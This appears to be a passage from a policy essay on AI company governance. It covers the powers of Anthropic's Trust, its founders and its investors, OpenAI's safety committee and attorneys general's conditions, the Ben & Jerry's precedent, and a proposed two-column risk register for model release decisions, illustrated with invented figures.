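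Who can overrule the trustees matters more, and accounts of this have changed. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School write in their paper *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can end the Trust and remove its directors. Gioino (2026) reported on the paper in June, before the prospectus was public, in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. An earlier LessWrong post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, had instead concluded from the company's charter that the Trust's special share would last until the Trust gave it up.

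Under the prospectus, the seven founders and the employees can together overrule the Trust, according to thezvi. The founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Employees vote separately on certain protections, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. The filing, as quoted by Lichtenberg, tells public investors that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

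This protects the mandate from investors who want faster releases. But the people who can now overrule the Trust include the executives whom its directors supervise. Fried thought investors' power to end the Trust would keep the trustees from going too far, because they would back down to avoid removal. If he is right, the trustees might now back down in a dispute with the founders, which is the kind of dispute a safety trust most needs to be able to win.

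Whether the founders' control protects safety depends on the founders. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 245 million shares for Amodei, worth about $20 billion at the offering price, so he would keep about $4 billion. The pledge weakens his interest in a high share price, though the charities will also benefit from one. Control can also work against safety. Meta, for example, resisted shareholders who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings for years before it agreed to the August payment, according to The Straits Times.

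Each founder has one vote on how to use the founders' share, and if most of them cannot agree, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. The founders' share expires once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the Trust's share has no expiry date. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that after the founders' share expires, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a takeover slower.

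Anthropic has also added a safety and risk committee to its board, which KSL says consists of the chief executive of Novartis and a former White House official. But because the Trust controls the board majority, Nasdaq's rules exempt the company from having a fully independent nominating committee, and Anthropic used the exemption to seat its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. On the day of the listing, The Tech Portal described the same division of power between the Trust and the founders that the October filing had set out. No public dispute between the two has yet tested that division.

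### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's mandate is stronger on paper. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can veto safety decisions. The attorneys general of Delaware and California attached conditions to OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. Its chair may observe the company's board meetings but not sit on the board.

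In the release example, these conditions would bar the directors from counting the $2 billion, so they would have to consider only whether releasing now served the mission. They might still release the model, perhaps because they thought patients or defenders needed it. An attorney general can also enforce the conditions on behalf of people who own no shares, which is a substantial advantage over the ordinary balancing duty.

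Fried doubts the arrangement will last. He told Gioino that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose the current board, and that nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board. A director who approved a sales plan in one meeting would then have to disregard it in the next. Fried also thinks OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to relax the agreement if it made a share offering difficult.

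He and Reiter base their wider argument on what happened when directors responsible for protecting a company's mission used their power. Unilever bought the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and in 2022 Unilever gave the partner permanent rights to sell in Israel, which the directors had tried to prevent. At OpenAI, the non-profit's board dismissed Altman in 2023, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave, Altman returned, and the directors who had pushed for safety lost their seats.

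These cases suggest that a legal right to overrule a company is of little use if employees, investors or customers will not accept its use. Two cases cannot show that guardians always fail, and neither dispute began with a model failing a published test. A committee would find it easier to defend blocking a release if it did so because of a limit set months earlier. It would also help if employees had agreed to the limit in advance, since their threat to leave defeated OpenAI's board.

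### Two columns that cannot offset each other

A developer can apply the idea behind OpenAI's conditions by giving each entry in its own register one column for harm to the firm and another for harm to the public, each with its own tolerance. The company could go ahead only if both columns were within tolerance. The table applies this to the release example, using invented tolerances. A 0.5% chance of such a large catastrophe would be far too high by the standards of other industries, but the figure keeps the arithmetic simple.

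| | Harm to the firm | Harm to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | Expected cost of $3 billion | 0.5% chance of the catastrophe |
| Release now | $0.5 billion: within tolerance | 1%: above tolerance |
| Wait | $2.25 billion: within tolerance | 0.5%: within tolerance |
| Who estimates it | Chief financial officer | Chief risk officer, checked by outside evaluators |

Waiting would cost the firm an expected $2.25 billion, made up of $2 billion in lost profit and a 0.5% chance of paying $50 billion. That is $1.75 billion more than releasing now, but the rule bars managers from using the difference to justify a 1% risk to the public. Insurance would lower the firm's expected cost but not the public's. The rule also bars managers from bankrupting the company and defending it as good for the public.

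Sometimes every option would exceed someone's risk tolerance. If waiting cost $60 billion, for example, the developer could neither release the model nor afford the delay. It would need another plan, such as selling access only to vetted customers or raising money to get through the delay. If the board made an exception instead, it should have to record whose tolerance it had exceeded and why.

Under Delaware's balancing duty, a public benefit corporation could adopt this rule as company policy, but it could also drop the rule. If the company committed to announcing any change before its next release, employees, investors and the public would have time to object.

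The rule will block some releases that would have done more good than harm. A model with a 0.6% chance of causing the catastrophe might also help researchers find a treatment that saves thousands of lives, but those lives don't count under a strict limit. The company could add benefits to the public's column, but the people who want to release the model would then have a reason to exaggerate them. A reasonable compromise is to count only benefits that lower the same risk, such as helping defenders prevent attacks.

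The rule also costs the developer in the example $2 billion that a rival without the rule would keep, and the rival might use its lead to release something worse. A regulator could remove that disadvantage by requiring both columns from every frontier developer.

Lawyers will dislike the risk register's column for harm to the public because it records a numerical estimate of harm the company knew might happen. Legislators could limit the use of honest entries in court, but victims would then lose evidence they might need. A narrower protection might cover only entries the company shared with a regulator before an accident.

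Finally, finance staff can forecast a few months of lost sales much better than anyone can estimate the chance of a catastrophe. If directors give more weight to the column with the better data, commercial losses will continue to decide the outcome. The public's column therefore needs a safety margin, although this would make the rule even more expensive.
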